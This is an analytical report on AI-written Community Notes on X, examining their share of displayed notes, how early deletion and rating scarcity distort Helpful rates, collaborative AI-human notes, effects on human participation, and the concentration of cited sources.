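In June the Community Writer produced 52% of all Helpful notes and 55% of the views those notes received, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. These figures leave out collaborative notes. On posts where the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time, not counting notes that their authors later deleted.

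This is a large change from the MIT trial, where most human notes on shared posts came before the AI note. Access to the XXL feed probably explains much of the change, because posts appear there hours earlier. Notes help most soon after a post is published, so the gain in speed may matter as much as the gain in volume.

Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% had notes only from people. Miller and colleagues infer that on the 42%, human contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. Some probably did, but others may never have seen the post, or might have written a good note an hour later if there had been no AI note. The 42% therefore does not show how many of these posts would have gone uncorrected without AI writers.

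The number of Helpful notes per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Miller and colleagues attribute this partly to AI writers, which very likely contributed, given how many of the notes they wrote. But some of the increase may be due to X's Gaussian scorer, which has been in use since November 2025 and made publication easier. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told Indicator, a site that reports on online deception, that the growing number of AI notes on display shows that people value them. Raters did approve each of those notes, but the number also grows when AI writers submit more at the same success rate.

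### How deletion changes the rates

A note that the program deletes early cannot reach Not Helpful status, so the Community Writer's rate of Not Helpful notes would look good even if its notes were no better than anyone else's. Miller and colleagues therefore count deleted notes and Not Helpful notes together as "low quality". They also simulate what would have happened if the Deletion Model had applied to every writer. The combined measure is fairer, but it may be too harsh on the Community Writer because some deleted notes would have stayed undecided.

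Deleting notes that were not rated Helpful also raises a writer's Helpful rate if the deleted notes are not counted. If a program submits 1,000 notes, 90 become Helpful and it deletes 400 of the others, its Helpful rate is 9% of all submissions but 15% of the remaining notes. Counting deleted notes, DiResta found that about 9% of the notes from X's accounts were Helpful, similar to other leading AI writers and below some of the most prolific human writers. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reported 18.0% for all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026, more than double the human rate. The two figures also cover different periods and mixes of writers, so they do not show that AI notes got worse.

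The apparent efficiency of the Community Writer has a similar explanation. Of the ratings given to its notes, 29% went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for human top writers. If one note in ten succeeds and collects 60 ratings, while the other nine fail and collect 30 each, only 18% of the ratings go to the successful note. If a program deletes the nine failures after ten ratings each, the share rises to 40% without any change in the quality of the notes. Early deletion saves raters time, but the 29% figure is weak evidence of how well the Community Writer writes.

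Miller and colleagues also compare notes that had enough ratings for a fair chance at a verdict, counting every deleted note as well. On this measure the Community Writer had the highest Helpful rate of any group, but its lead over other AI writers was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037). The groups also worked on different posts. Other AI writers wrote 95% of their notes on posts from the Small and Large feeds, where more posts deserve a note, which raises their success rate, but the posts are older, which lowers it.

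Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for the feeds or for how much each writer cost to run. Posts were not randomly assigned to writers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of writing good notes from that of choosing posts well, starting early or deleting notes at the right time. They also evaluated their own system and measured its success by raters' approval, which X had trained several of the system's components to predict. Outsiders can use the public data to recheck the ratings and statuses, but the paper includes no independent check of the notes' accuracy.

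X is planning a forum to compare AI writers directly. A convincing test would give several writers the same randomly chosen posts at the same time and switch off deletion for all of them. Specialists could then check a sample of the notes for accuracy without knowing which writer produced each one or how raters had voted.

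## AI drafts revised with human suggestions

X's Community Writer gets feedback from ratings, which record how many people disliked a note and which standard complaints they ticked. Collaborative notes, which X launched in February 2026, also let people explain in their own words what is wrong with an AI draft. De and colleagues (2026) studied all collaborative notes up to 5 May, covering 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Bridging scores generally rose as the model revised its drafts, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status.

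### From request to locked note

When a top writer requests a note, the system gives Grok the post, its replies and media, and any existing notes. Grok checks sources before it writes a draft. Automatic checks reject drafts that are not in English, look like spam, have an unusual style or score low on a model's estimate of accuracy. If a draft fails, the system tries again up to ten times.

Contributors can add a written suggestion to their rating. When considering an update, the model assesses whether the story has changed, which suggestions to adopt and whether the new text differs enough from the old. It readily replaces a Not Helpful version, but replaces a Helpful one only for a strong reason, such as an inaccuracy. Revisions can continue until the status locks, two weeks after the last change.

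Each new version of a collaborative note counts as a separate note and starts with no ratings, so raters who reject one version often get another to rate. When the note changes, X notifies the people who made suggestions, and they can see whether the model adopted their idea and why, according to Roboin's *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026).

X has widened access since the launch. Contributors now need a Writing Impact of 5, down from 10, to request a collaborative note. Writing Impact is roughly a person's Helpful notes minus their Not Helpful ones. Anyone who can write notes and has a non-negative Writing Impact can make suggestions. Miller and colleagues still called the feature a pilot in September 2026. Keith Coleman told Engadget at the launch that X might bring suggestions to outside AI writers if the experiment went well, but Miller and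 colleagues list no such function in the interface for those writers.

### What people suggested and what the model adopted

Written suggestions made up about 5% of the feedback. De and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to sort them by intent, and its labels closely matched those of two human annotators. The table leaves out 143 suggestions that were too short or garbled to classify.

| What the suggestion did | Share | Example, paraphrased |
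|---|---|---|
| Challenged a claim in the draft | 40.1% | The full clip shows that she was talking about Israel |
| Argued about whether a note was needed, or about programme rules | 21.4% | Note not needed |
| Asked for more context | 15.7% | Explain the difference between net worth and cash |
| Criticised a source | 7.3% | Wikipedia is not reliable enough |
| Expressed a personal or moral judgement | 6.7% | Why defend this man? |
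| Objected to AI notes | 4.8% | Notes are for the community, not a bot |
| Proposed changes to wording or layout | 4.1% | Put the sources on a new line |

The model adopted, at least in part, 37.7% of the source critiques and 31.3% of the editing suggestions, compared with 4% of the objections to AI and 1.2% of the value judgements. These rates cover 7,004 suggestions, presumably those on drafts that the model later replaced. Suggestions with checkable details or a link were also adopted more often, but nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing checkable and only 13% had a link.

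De and colleagues used Grok 4.20 to judge whether the AI note writer had "adopted" a suggestion. They gave Grok the old version, the new version and the suggestion, using X's own prompt, which includes an instruction to answer "no" when in doubt. They describe no human check of these answers. A match also does not prove that the suggestion caused the change, because the AI note writer could have found the same correction in a fresh search.

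### Does the model filter out noise or dissent?

Only people rate collaborative notes, as Li and colleagues proposed, but a model decides which objections lead to changes in the text before people rate it.

The low adoption rate for value judgements looks mostly like a sensible filter. The category covers insults, personal opinions and off-topic remarks, most of which a factual note probably couldn't use. The filter also offers some protection against organised groups, because the model can leave a falsehood out of a note even if a hundred followers of an account demand its inclusion.

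Objections to AI notes can be reasonable without giving the model anything to rewrite, and so can many comments that a post needs no note. De and colleagues describe no way for a suggestion to make the system withdraw a draft, so the only possible results are a new version or no change. People who think the note should not exist can rate it "not helpful", but if enough of them do, the model writes another version and they have to object again.

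The harder cases are factual disputes in which the model is wrong. For example, a local resident may know that a photograph shows a different street, but no web page contains that information. A model that relies on published sources may reject the resident's correction, and if X applies its accuracy check to revisions, that check could also block the correction. Such errors would matter most on breaking news, where people are supposed to have an advantage over AI.

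Researchers could test whether the model treats political dissent fairly by comparing how often it adopts similar suggestions, backed by the same kind of evidence, from left-leaning and right-leaning contributors. Adoption rates by type of suggestion cannot show this. If the model adopted one side's suggestions more often, it would be shaping the note before bridging could correct for the bias. Specialists could also check a sample of rejected factual challenges to see how many were right.

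### Did the suggestions improve the notes?

On average, a note's last version and its best version both had significantly higher bridging scores than its first draft. Notes that went through more versions gained more. De and colleagues conclude that human feedback makes the notes more helpful. This is plausible, but their comparisons would show some improvement even if the suggestions had no effect.

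The highest-scoring version of a note is bound to look better than the first, because scores based on few ratings vary a lot by chance. Suppose a note has three equally good versions, and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest score will be about 0.08 above the first on average. With seven versions, the difference is about 0.14.

Comparing the last version with the first avoids selecting the highest-scoring version, but chance can still inflate the measured gain. The model replaces low-scoring versions more readily, and some of them scored low by bad luck. Their replacements will tend to score higher even if they are no better, a pattern called regression to the mean. De and colleagues found much larger gains for versions that started with low scores. They attribute this to weaker notes having more room to improve, but regression to the mean would produce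 the same result.

A different bias lowers the scores of later versions. Many raters do not come back after a revision, and fewer ratings mean a lower bridging score. For example, an old version might have twelve ratings and a new one six. If raters like both equally, with an average of 0.6 left over after the usual adjustments, the old version scores 0.34 and the new one 0.24 under the formula given earlier. The true gain from revision could therefore be larger or smaller than the difference in scores.

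De and colleagues also examined which kinds of suggestions were associated with larger gains. They could use only 285 revisions, about 3% of the total, because the model had to adopt at least one suggestion and the versions before and after both needed a score. Gains were larger by 0.085 when the model adopted a challenge to a claim, by 0.086 for comments about programme policy and by 0.081 for edits. Source critiques, which the model adopted most often, had no statistically clear effect. The sample is too small to conclude that they don't help, but the suggestions the model adopts most often may not be the ones raters value most.

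Gains were 0.034 smaller when at least one suggestion came from someone with a rater factor above 0.5 or below -0.5. Strong partisans may push notes towards wording that only one side likes. They may also be drawn to divisive posts, where broad agreement is hard to reach with any revision, and the regression did not adjust for topic. The finding is a poor reason to ignore partisan suggestions, because it shows smaller gains rather than losses, and a partisan may be the person most motivated to find an error.

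X could measure the effect of suggestions by having the model research and rewrite a random half of the drafts without seeing any. New raters could then compare the two sets of notes without knowing which was which. This would separate what people contributed from what the model learned by searching again a few hours later.

### Why so few reached Helpful status

Over the same period, 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes reached Helpful status, compared with 1.8% of collaborative notes. Collaborative notes also had lower bridging scores on every topic De and colleagues compared, and those that got a verdict took longer to get it. The 14.1% figure may be inflated because AI writers can delete failing notes, but deletions could explain only part of such a large gap.

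Counting every version of a note separately would explain little of the low Helpful rate. If the 1.8% refers to versions, about 345 of them reached Helpful status. Even if each was on a different post, only 3.3% of the posts with a collaborative note got a Helpful one.

A lack of ratings explains much more. Collaborative notes had a median of 5 raters across all their versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. A note with five ratings, each leaving 0.8 after the usual adjustments, would score only 0.29 in X's main scorer, below the 0.40 it needs. The typical collaborative note therefore had almost no chance of passing that scorer, however good it was. Some of the difference in ratings may be a result of notes being displayed, since notes that X displays attract more ratings. But most human and other AI notes never reach Helpful status either, and their medians were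 still higher.

Revision makes the shortage of raters worse. Of the people who rated a note's first version, 40.9% also rated the second, 30.5% the third and 21.7% the fifth. If ten people rate the first version, about four also rate the second, so the second needs about six new raters to reach ten again.

De and colleagues propose carrying ratings over from the old version of a note to the new one. If people who rated both versions liked the new one more, the system could raise the ratings from everyone who saw only the old one. This would save effort, but the people who return may be unusual, for instance because X has just told them that the model adopted their suggestion. It would also count people as approving text they had never read. De and colleagues also recommend notifying earlier raters and asking them to look again, which avoids this second problem.

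Collaborative notes may also be written on harder posts. On 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note, nobody had proposed an ordinary human or AI note. Some of these posts may be difficult to check, while others may be too obscure to attract raters or may not need a note, which would fit the many "note not needed" comments. But top writers may also have requested a draft instead of writing their own note, in which case the lack of other notes is weak evidence of difficulty. Comparing collaborative and ordinary notes only on the roughly 2,500 posts that had both would control for differences between posts.

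Even so, 65.9% of the posts with a Helpful collaborative note had no other Helpful note. As with the Community Writer's notes, someone might have corrected some of those posts anyway.

Some contributors do not want to help an AI. The 502 suggestions that objected to AI notes probably undercount them, because people who dislike the idea can stay away. But other AI notes also carry an AI label, and their median number of raters was more than twice that of collaborative notes, so dislike of AI cannot explain why collaborative notes did so much worse. Contributors may be put off by being expected to write suggestions or by having to judge the same note repeatedly. De and colleagues had no survey that could separate these reasons.

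### Who takes part

The people who rate collaborative notes are mostly experienced contributors, and 83.3% of them had already earned the right to write notes. On average, they had cast 936 ratings and had been rating for 984 days, compared with 252 ratings and 908 days for people who rated other notes in the same period.

Raters of collaborative notes were also more politically divided. De and colleagues measured this with the bimodality coefficient, for which values above about 0.555 suggest a distribution with two peaks. The coefficient of the rater factors was 0.664 for collaborative notes and 0.551 for others. Having raters from both sides is useful for bridging but makes agreement harder. With only five raters, each equally likely to come from either side, one side would supply at most one rater 37.5% of the time.

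Political variety also does not guarantee variety in knowledge. Experienced contributors on the left and right may share habits, such as trusting the same kinds of source, and may miss what a nurse or a local resident would notice. In the small regression, long tenure and the right to write notes made no clear difference to how much suggestions helped, so De and colleagues see promise in newer contributors. However, X only lets people make suggestions once they have earned the right to write notes, which excludes many newer contributors.

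### How human pairs compare

People can also improve notes by working with each other. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) asked 432 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans to write notes on political posts. Each person first wrote a note alone, then discussed the post with a partner in a chat and agreed on a joint note. Three doctoral students from outside the United States rated the individual notes 2.9 out of 10 for helpfulness and the joint notes 3.4, an increase of about 17%. Ordinary raters saw a smaller improvement, which was statistically clear only among Republicans.

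Everyone wrote alone first, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. This does not affect the comparison between pairs who could see each other's party and pairs who could not, because they were assigned at random. The experts' ratings rose by 0.76 when party was hidden and by 0.16 when it was visible. Among ordinary raters, the gain disappeared when partners knew each other's party. Mixed pairs improved notes on Republican posts more than Republican pairs did (0.78 against 0.11), but the make-up of the pair made no clear difference on Democratic posts.

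These results favour having contributors to X's collaborative notes send suggestions to a model under aliases, since a good argument can then enter the note without its author's party label. But Juncosa and colleagues had partners answer each other's objections and agree on the final text. On X, a model settles the disagreement, and contributors can only rate the result or try another suggestion. X could add some of that exchange by letting contributors with different viewpoints discuss proposed changes under aliases before the model rewrites the note.

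## Who writes the notes now, and whether people are leaving

The share of displayed notes written by AI rose from zero to half in about eight months. X's public data show which accounts joined through the AI interface, so outsiders could follow the rise as it happened. CJR and Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* contains the earliest counts.

| Period | AI share of shown notes | Whose notes the figure counts | Source |
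|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 5–10% a day | Eight AI writers | CJR |
| December 2025 | 11% | All AI writers | Indicator |
| Early January 2026 | About 18% | All AI writers | Indicator |
| Early February 2026 | 22.9% | All AI writers | Indicator |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3% | Eight AI writers | Indicator |
| June 2026 | 52% | X's own writer only | Miller and colleagues |
| September 2026 | 55% | X's own writer only | DiResta |

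R Street estimates that AI wrote 13.9% of notes from September 2025 to March 2026. That average includes early months when AI writers produced few notes. They wrote 93 in September and 8,109 in February.

The last two rows understate AI's share because they count only X's accounts, which wrote more than 90% of all AI notes in September. If the other AI writers had their notes shown about as often, AI wrote between 55% and 61% of the notes shown that month. Most of the growth came between February and May, and it has been much slower since.

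Early-year forecasts of AI's share of notes were too low. In February, Indicator expected AI to account for half of shown notes by December. R Street expected AI to write 10% to 20% of all proposed notes by mid-2026, but X's AI writer alone wrote 41% of them in June.

AI accounts rose more by writing many notes than by having a high success rate. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, counted 1,143 notes since September from Zesty Walnut Grackle, the AI writer that produced the false draft about the Boston protest. Of those, 174 (15%) were rated Helpful, the most of any contributor. One human contributor had 53 of 69 notes (77%) rated Helpful.

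The "human" share also includes some automation, because "human" in these statistics only means that an account did not join through the AI interface. Indicator's *The top Community Notes contributor is an antivirus startup* traced the most active account to Web3 Antivirus, a company that uses an automated process to put notes on posts promoting cryptocurrency scams. This is probably the account that CJR found had written over fifty thousand notes in a year without using the AI interface. Seven months at that pace would produce about 29,000 notes, nearly as many as all the AI writers in R Street's data produced.

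### X as the main writer

In May, Indicator wrote that the power to correct posts was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". R Street also said that small operators, often individuals, ran the most productive AI writers, and it argued against state AI laws partly because such people would struggle to comply. But R Street acknowledged in the same study that it could not determine who ran the accounts.

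In early autumn, Miller and colleagues published their paper, X released the writer's code with a list of the accounts it had used, and Jay Baxter of the Community Notes team described the system in a thread. On 16 October, DiResta and two Indicator journalists reported that X itself had been running the accounts behind most of the published notes.

Critics argue that Community Notes was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from the company, but that X is now "reclaiming much of that power". X replies that people still rate every note and that its AI note writer uses the same interface and has the same quotas as other AI writers. Miller and colleagues say they run several accounts to test experimental features while keeping a reliable version in service.

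X's answer is about who approves notes, but the criticism is mostly about who proposes them. Writing was already concentrated before AI. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found that the top 7.5% of authors wrote half of all Helpful notes in 2024. That was at least 3,000 people, since about 40,000 were writing notes each month by late 2024. Now a single company writes more than half, and it also sets the quotas and runs the scoring.

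Raters can see from the label that AI generated a note, but not that X did, so for months they judged X's notes without being told whose they were. Some might have been more suspicious had they known, and others more trusting. Outsiders could usefully check whether X's writer proposes notes on posts by X's owner or about the company as often as other writers do, because the public data include the identifier of every post with a note.

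### R Street's verdict success rate

R Street's study is the largest outside comparison of AI and human notes. It covers 423,915 notes, of which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464. By 23 March 2026, 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes had Helpful status, while 2.3% of the AI notes and 4.1% of the human notes had Not Helpful status.

Most notes never get a verdict, so R Street introduced a second measure that leaves the undecided ones out:

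verdict success rate = Helpful / (Helpful + Not Helpful)

AI notes score 88.8% (5,673 of 6,391) and human notes 68.5% (35,118 of 51,248) on the measure of quality that R Street considers better. R Street prefers it because it does not penalise a writer when too few people rate a note.

But it also excludes notes that many people rated and disagreed about. A writer with 5 Helpful notes, none rejected and 95 that split raters along political lines would score 100%. A writer with 30 Helpful notes, 10 rejected and 60 undecided would score only 75%, despite getting six times as many notes shown.

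R Street's 88.8% success rate for AI notes appears to depend heavily on how undecided notes are counted. About 22,500 AI notes were undecided. R Street classed only 7,040 of these as short of ratings and attributes the other 15,500 or so to a filter that blocks notes with one-sided support. If those count as failures, the success rate falls to 26%, close to the 27.9% that Li and Bakker found among their AI notes with at least thirty ratings. R Street gives no such breakdown for human notes, so its study can't show whether AI or human notes would have the higher success rate by this measure.

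The same problem affects R Street's main projection. R Street estimates that 6,193 of the 7,040 notes with too few ratings would become Helpful if enough people rated them, nearly doubling the AI total. This assumes that these notes would succeed as often as notes that already have a verdict, and that hardly any would divide raters. If 26% became Helpful, the gain would be about 1,800 notes.

Early deletion also inflates this measure, because notes deleted before raters can reject them are left out of the denominator. R Street does not mention this. The whole AI advantage would disappear if AI writers had deleted about 1,900 notes that raters would otherwise have rejected, equivalent to 6% of the AI notes in the dataset. Neither R Street nor Miller and colleagues report how many notes AI writers deleted in those months, so the size of the bias is unknown.

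AI notes probably attract fewer outright rejections. In Li and Bakker's trial, the verdict success rate works out at 92% for AI notes and 81% for human notes on the same posts, but the human notes reached Helpful status more often. This rate is reasonable evidence that raters seldom reject AI notes, but poor evidence that nine in ten are good enough to show.

R Street also notes that the seven busiest AI accounts all had verdict success rates above 86%, and takes this as a sign that quality holds up at high volume. But if X was already running several of them, their similar scores may just reflect one system using several names.

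### Why the Helpful rates disagree

| Source | Notes written | AI notes | Human notes | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% | One AI writer's notes, and human notes on the same posts |
| R Street | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% | Notes on all posts; deletions not mentioned |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% | Notes on all posts, without collaborative notes |
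| Miller and colleagues | June 2026 | 9.1% | Not given on this basis | Posts on which X's writer submitted a note, including deleted ones |
| DiResta | Reported in October 2026 | About 9% | Not given | Notes by X's accounts, including deleted ones |

The human rates differ mainly because they cover different posts. About 9% of human notes across all of X become Helpful, compared with 18% on the posts that Li and Bakker's program chose. Users had already flagged those posts, and the program had rated its case for a note as good. AI writers get all their posts from feeds of flagged posts, whereas people can write about any post they like. R Street's two-to-one advantage for AI may therefore reflect the choice of posts more than the quality of the writing.

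People can also submit notes arguing that a post is *not* misleading, which the interface doesn't let AI writers do. These made up 17.6% of human notes in R Street's data, but they explain only a small part of the gap. Even if none of them became Helpful, the rate for the remaining human notes would be 10.9%.

The field trial's AI rate of 13.1% is lower than R Street's 18.0% partly because the trial's AI writer submitted its notes late. The 9% figures include deleted notes, which could explain the whole gap between them and R Street's figure if AI writers deleted about half their notes.

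The number of notes counted as Helpful also depends on when their status is checked. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, with higher rates for health and politics and lower rates for science and the economy. R Street checked the status of all its notes on one day in March, when the newest had had little time to reach Helpful status and the older ones had had months to lose it.

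### The decline before AI writers

Human participation was falling well before AI writers arrived. Indicator found 26% fewer notes in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, and 8.4% fewer monthly active authors. AI writers were present for only the last two of those months, and their notes slightly raised the 2025 total. *HelloFresh* (2024) counted about 100,000 proposed notes in January 2024, while R Street counted between 54,000 and 70,000 human notes a month from September 2025 onwards.

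Newcomers were also staying for less time. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, 63% of authors who started in early 2023 were still active six months after their first note, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. The share of notes that became Helpful fell too, from a peak of 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% fourteen months later. New recruits replaced most of the people who left, so the number of monthly authors levelled off at around 40,000, as Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found.

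AI may have contributed to the earlier decline in a different way, since someone who can ask a chatbot whether a post is true has less reason to write a note about it. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite Zhou and Hou (2026), who found that engagement with Community Notes decreased when X introduced Grok.

### After AI writers arrived

R Street saw no displacement of human writers, because human output held roughly steady while AI output grew. But its data end in March 2026, when AI wrote 12.7% of that month's notes, so they don't cover the larger test that came afterwards.

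Rough estimates from X's June figures show that people were still proposing notes. The Community Writer submitted about 40,000 notes in four weeks, 41% of the total, so everyone else wrote about 58,000. If other AI writers contributed a tenth of all AI notes, their maximum share in September, people wrote at least 53,000. That is about 57,000 in a full month, which is still within R Street's range.

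However, the number of human notes being shown fell by somewhere between 16% and 28% in the year after the first AI writer began. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of Helpful notes rose by 86% over that period, so for every 100 just before the first AI writer, all of them human by the usual definition, there were 186 a year later. X's accounts wrote 55% of September's Helpful notes, which leaves 84 of the 186 for everyone else, or about 72 for humans if other AI writers had their largest plausible share.

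A second estimate also suggests a fall, from about 172 Helpful human notes a day in R Street's data to at most 120 a day in June, based on X's figures. Both estimates combine rounded percentages from different sources, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as "additive on top of human note writers". This is true of the total number of notes, but people also wrote fewer notes than before. Even if AI caused that entire fall, it added at least four notes for each human note it displaced.

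Several things could explain why people propose about as many notes as before but have fewer of them shown. An AI note may already be on display when a human note arrives, so raters see no need for another. Notes by X's AI writer also receive 22% of all ratings, which may leave fewer for other notes. People may be left with the harder posts. The share of human notes that were shown was also already falling in 2024 and early 2025, for reasons unrelated to AI writers.

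### Does having a note shown keep people writing?

If people write notes because they want them seen, showing fewer notes could eventually mean fewer writers. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested this by comparing newcomers whose first note scored just above the 0.40 threshold for being shown with those whose first note scored just below it. The two groups should be similar in skill and enthusiasm, so a jump at the threshold in how many wrote a second note would suggest that having their first note shown encouraged them to continue.

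The 2025 version of the study found a jump of about 5 percentage points, which was just statistically significant. But it used each note's final score, and a note can appear publicly before its score drops below 0.40. Of the notes that ended between 0.39 and 0.40, 78% had been shown at some point. The revised version removes the notes closest to the threshold and accounts for whether X ever showed each note. Its estimate is higher, at 9.6 points, but the confidence interval runs from −3.3 to 23.5, so an effect is still plausible but no longer established.

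The effect would also have to be much larger to explain the decline in retention. Only about one note in ten is shown. If being shown raises a newcomer's chance of writing again by 9.6 points, then showing no newcomers' notes would lower the average chance by only about one point, or about 2.4 points at the top of the confidence interval. Regular writers might respond more strongly after a long run of notes that weren't shown, but the study looked only at first notes.

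During a short outage in May 2025, X displayed no notes to anyone, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Many people therefore kept contributing without an audience, although Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues point out that some may not have noticed the outage.

Much less is known about raters, who matter more because the system depends on their judgement. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that 605,000 people wrote or rated notes in a month, but there seem to be no published monthly counts of human writers or raters after June 2026. Indirect evidence gives no sign that rating has collapsed. DiResta reports that 88% of notes are undecided and that this share has been fairly stable for three years. But early deletion and X's newer scoring model could keep the share steady even if people were rating less.

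Miller and colleagues suggest that AI could even help keep raters, because people enjoy seeing a note they rated go on display, but they offer no data on this. Some writers may also switch to suggesting edits to AI drafts, which De and colleagues think could make it easier to take part. Anyone counting only authors would wrongly conclude that these writers had left.

### Satisfied or pre-empted?

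In June, 42% of posts with a Helpful note had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people were satisfied with what AI had written. A less favourable explanation is that AI wrote notes first and people gave up, including some who could have written something better. It may also be that nobody would have written about these posts even without AI.

The existing data fit all three explanations. People are still writing about as many notes as before, which suggests that AI has not put them off writing in general, though they may have moved to other posts. Fewer human-written notes are being shown, which suggests that AI notes pre-empt some of them, but raters' limited time could also explain the fall.

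An experiment could separate them. X could hold back its AI notes for six hours on a random 5% of the posts its writer would otherwise cover, and ask outside AI writers to do the same. At June's volume, that would be about 70 posts a day, or nearly 2,000 in four weeks. If people wrote no more notes on those posts than on the others, AI was covering posts that people would have left without notes. If they wrote many more, AI had been replacing human work, and X could see whether the human notes were as good and how much later they came.

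To distinguish satisfied contributors from discouraged ones, X could randomly show contributors one of two AI drafts, either one that its models rate highly or one that they rate as borderline. Satisfied contributors should write their own note more often when they see the weaker draft, while discouraged ones would stay away in both cases. Holding AI notes back would not separate the two groups, since both would write more without them. X could also check whether contributors who rate an AI note "not helpful" go on to write an alternative.

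An experiment that limits AI notes on some posts but not others cannot show whether people eventually leave the programme, because the same contributors see both kinds of post. To test this, X would have to limit AI notes in some communities but not others for several months, for instance by introducing new AI capacity one language at a time. Simply comparing languages could mislead, because participation was already changing differently across them. Indicator found that the average number of people writing notes in Japanese grew by 8% in 2025 while the programme as a whole shrank.

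## Whether AI notes make sources and judgements more alike

When one company writes more than half of the displayed notes, those notes may become more alike. They could share a style, cite the same websites, cover the same topics and languages, or reach the same conclusions about what is true. A shared style is mostly harmless, but posts on neglected topics go uncorrected. Shared conclusions are more serious because they weaken the independence that makes agreement among raters good evidence. If several drafts on a post repeat one error, raters may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

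### Wording

The AI notes in Li and Bakker's trial read at about a tenth-grade American level on average, compared with seventh grade for the human notes, and software that scores emotional tone rated them more negative. These average differences in style don't show that AI notes resemble each other, which would require measuring the variation within each group.

Different models write similar answers to open-ended requests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 prompts. The average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while responses to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models produced identical sentences.

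Unrelated prompts are a weak comparison, though, because any two answers to one prompt share a subject and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt still scored above 0.8, the threshold for convergence. Pairs in the original data passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But without human answers to the same prompts, we can't tell whether people's answers would have varied more.

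Notes leave less room for variety than mottos do. Two good corrections of the same claim have to state the same fact in a sentence or two, and raters may prefer a neutral style. Li and Bakker report that when raters in the trial criticised a note, they called AI notes argumentative or biased 15.4% of the time and human notes 22.3% of the time. One drawback is that tone becomes less useful as a warning. Readers tend to be suspicious of an angry human note, but an AI note can sound just as calm when it is wrong.

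### Cited sources

Li and Bakker measured the share of notes that cited each website. R Street measured each website's share of about 67,700 links in notes by all AI writers, so its percentages would be lower even for the same notes.

| Website | AI notes in Li and Bakker's trial | Human notes on the same posts | Links by all AI writers (R Street) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 7.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
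| English Wikipedia | 7.2% | 7.6% | 5.7% |
| Instagram | 5.8% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| YouTube | 5.3% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| x.com | 4.2% | 18.7% | 8.0% |
| BBC | 4.2% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Snopes | 3.9% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

AI notes do not rely on a smaller set of websites overall. In the trial, the shares of the ten most-cited sites add up to 44.7% for AI notes and 41.2% for human notes, but AI notes had more links each (1.51 against 1.23). With an adjustment for this difference, the top ten received roughly 30% of AI links and 33% of human links. R Street's figure for all AI writers is also about 30%.

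R Street's figures for human notes are very different, with the top ten sites receiving only 4% of links. Some difference is to be expected, because R Street included notes on all kinds of posts, among them many cryptocurrency scams. But English Wikipedia received about 0.6% of human links in R Street's data and roughly 6% in the trial, and a different mix of posts seems unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. The trial is the safer basis for comparing people with AI, since both wrote about the same posts.

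Counting websites also makes the human notes look more concentrated than they are. Links to x.com can lead to millions of authors, including eyewitnesses and the person whose words are in dispute, whereas every Reuters article goes through one newsroom. The combined share of Reuters, the BBC, Snopes, CNN and Yahoo is 20.2% for AI notes and 4.7% for human notes. AI notes therefore depend much more on a few publishers' editorial judgement. If one of those publishers makes a mistake, more AI notes are likely to repeat it.

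These publishers are also somewhat more reliable than the outlets people cite. Li and Bakker used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news sources. On its scale from 0 to 5 for factual reporting, the outlets in AI notes averaged 3.48 and those in human notes 3.21. The AI notes also scored higher on a second set of ratings, which combines six expert assessments, by 0.79 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first comparison covers only 58% of AI links and 38% of human links, because the site doesn't rate most social media pages. A link to the original video on X would count as unrated, though it may be better evidence than a newspaper's summary of the video.

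Li and Bakker instructed their program to look for sources from across the political spectrum, and they caution that its behaviour may not be typical. R Street's data suggest that AI writers as a group also cite politically varied outlets. They linked to Al Jazeera 1,020 times, the *New York Times* 930 times, Fox News 929 times and the *Times of Israel* 526 times.

R Street also found frequent links to AP, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact, and concluded that AI writers depend on research by people. An AI writer can find a reporter's account of a phone call to an election office, but none of the AI writers described so far makes such calls. If news organisations did less of this research, AI writers would have less to cite, especially on new or local claims. Volunteers depend on journalism too, but some can supply first-hand knowledge.

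### Topics and languages

AI writers choose from the same feeds of flagged posts, which pushes them towards the same subjects. R Street found that they largely leave cryptocurrency scams to people. AI and human writers also label posts differently. AI writers labelled 39.4% of posts as manipulated media, compared with 13.3% for human writers, but used "outdated information" less often (9.4% against 23.9%). They chose "other" for 0.2% of posts, while people chose it for 14.8%.

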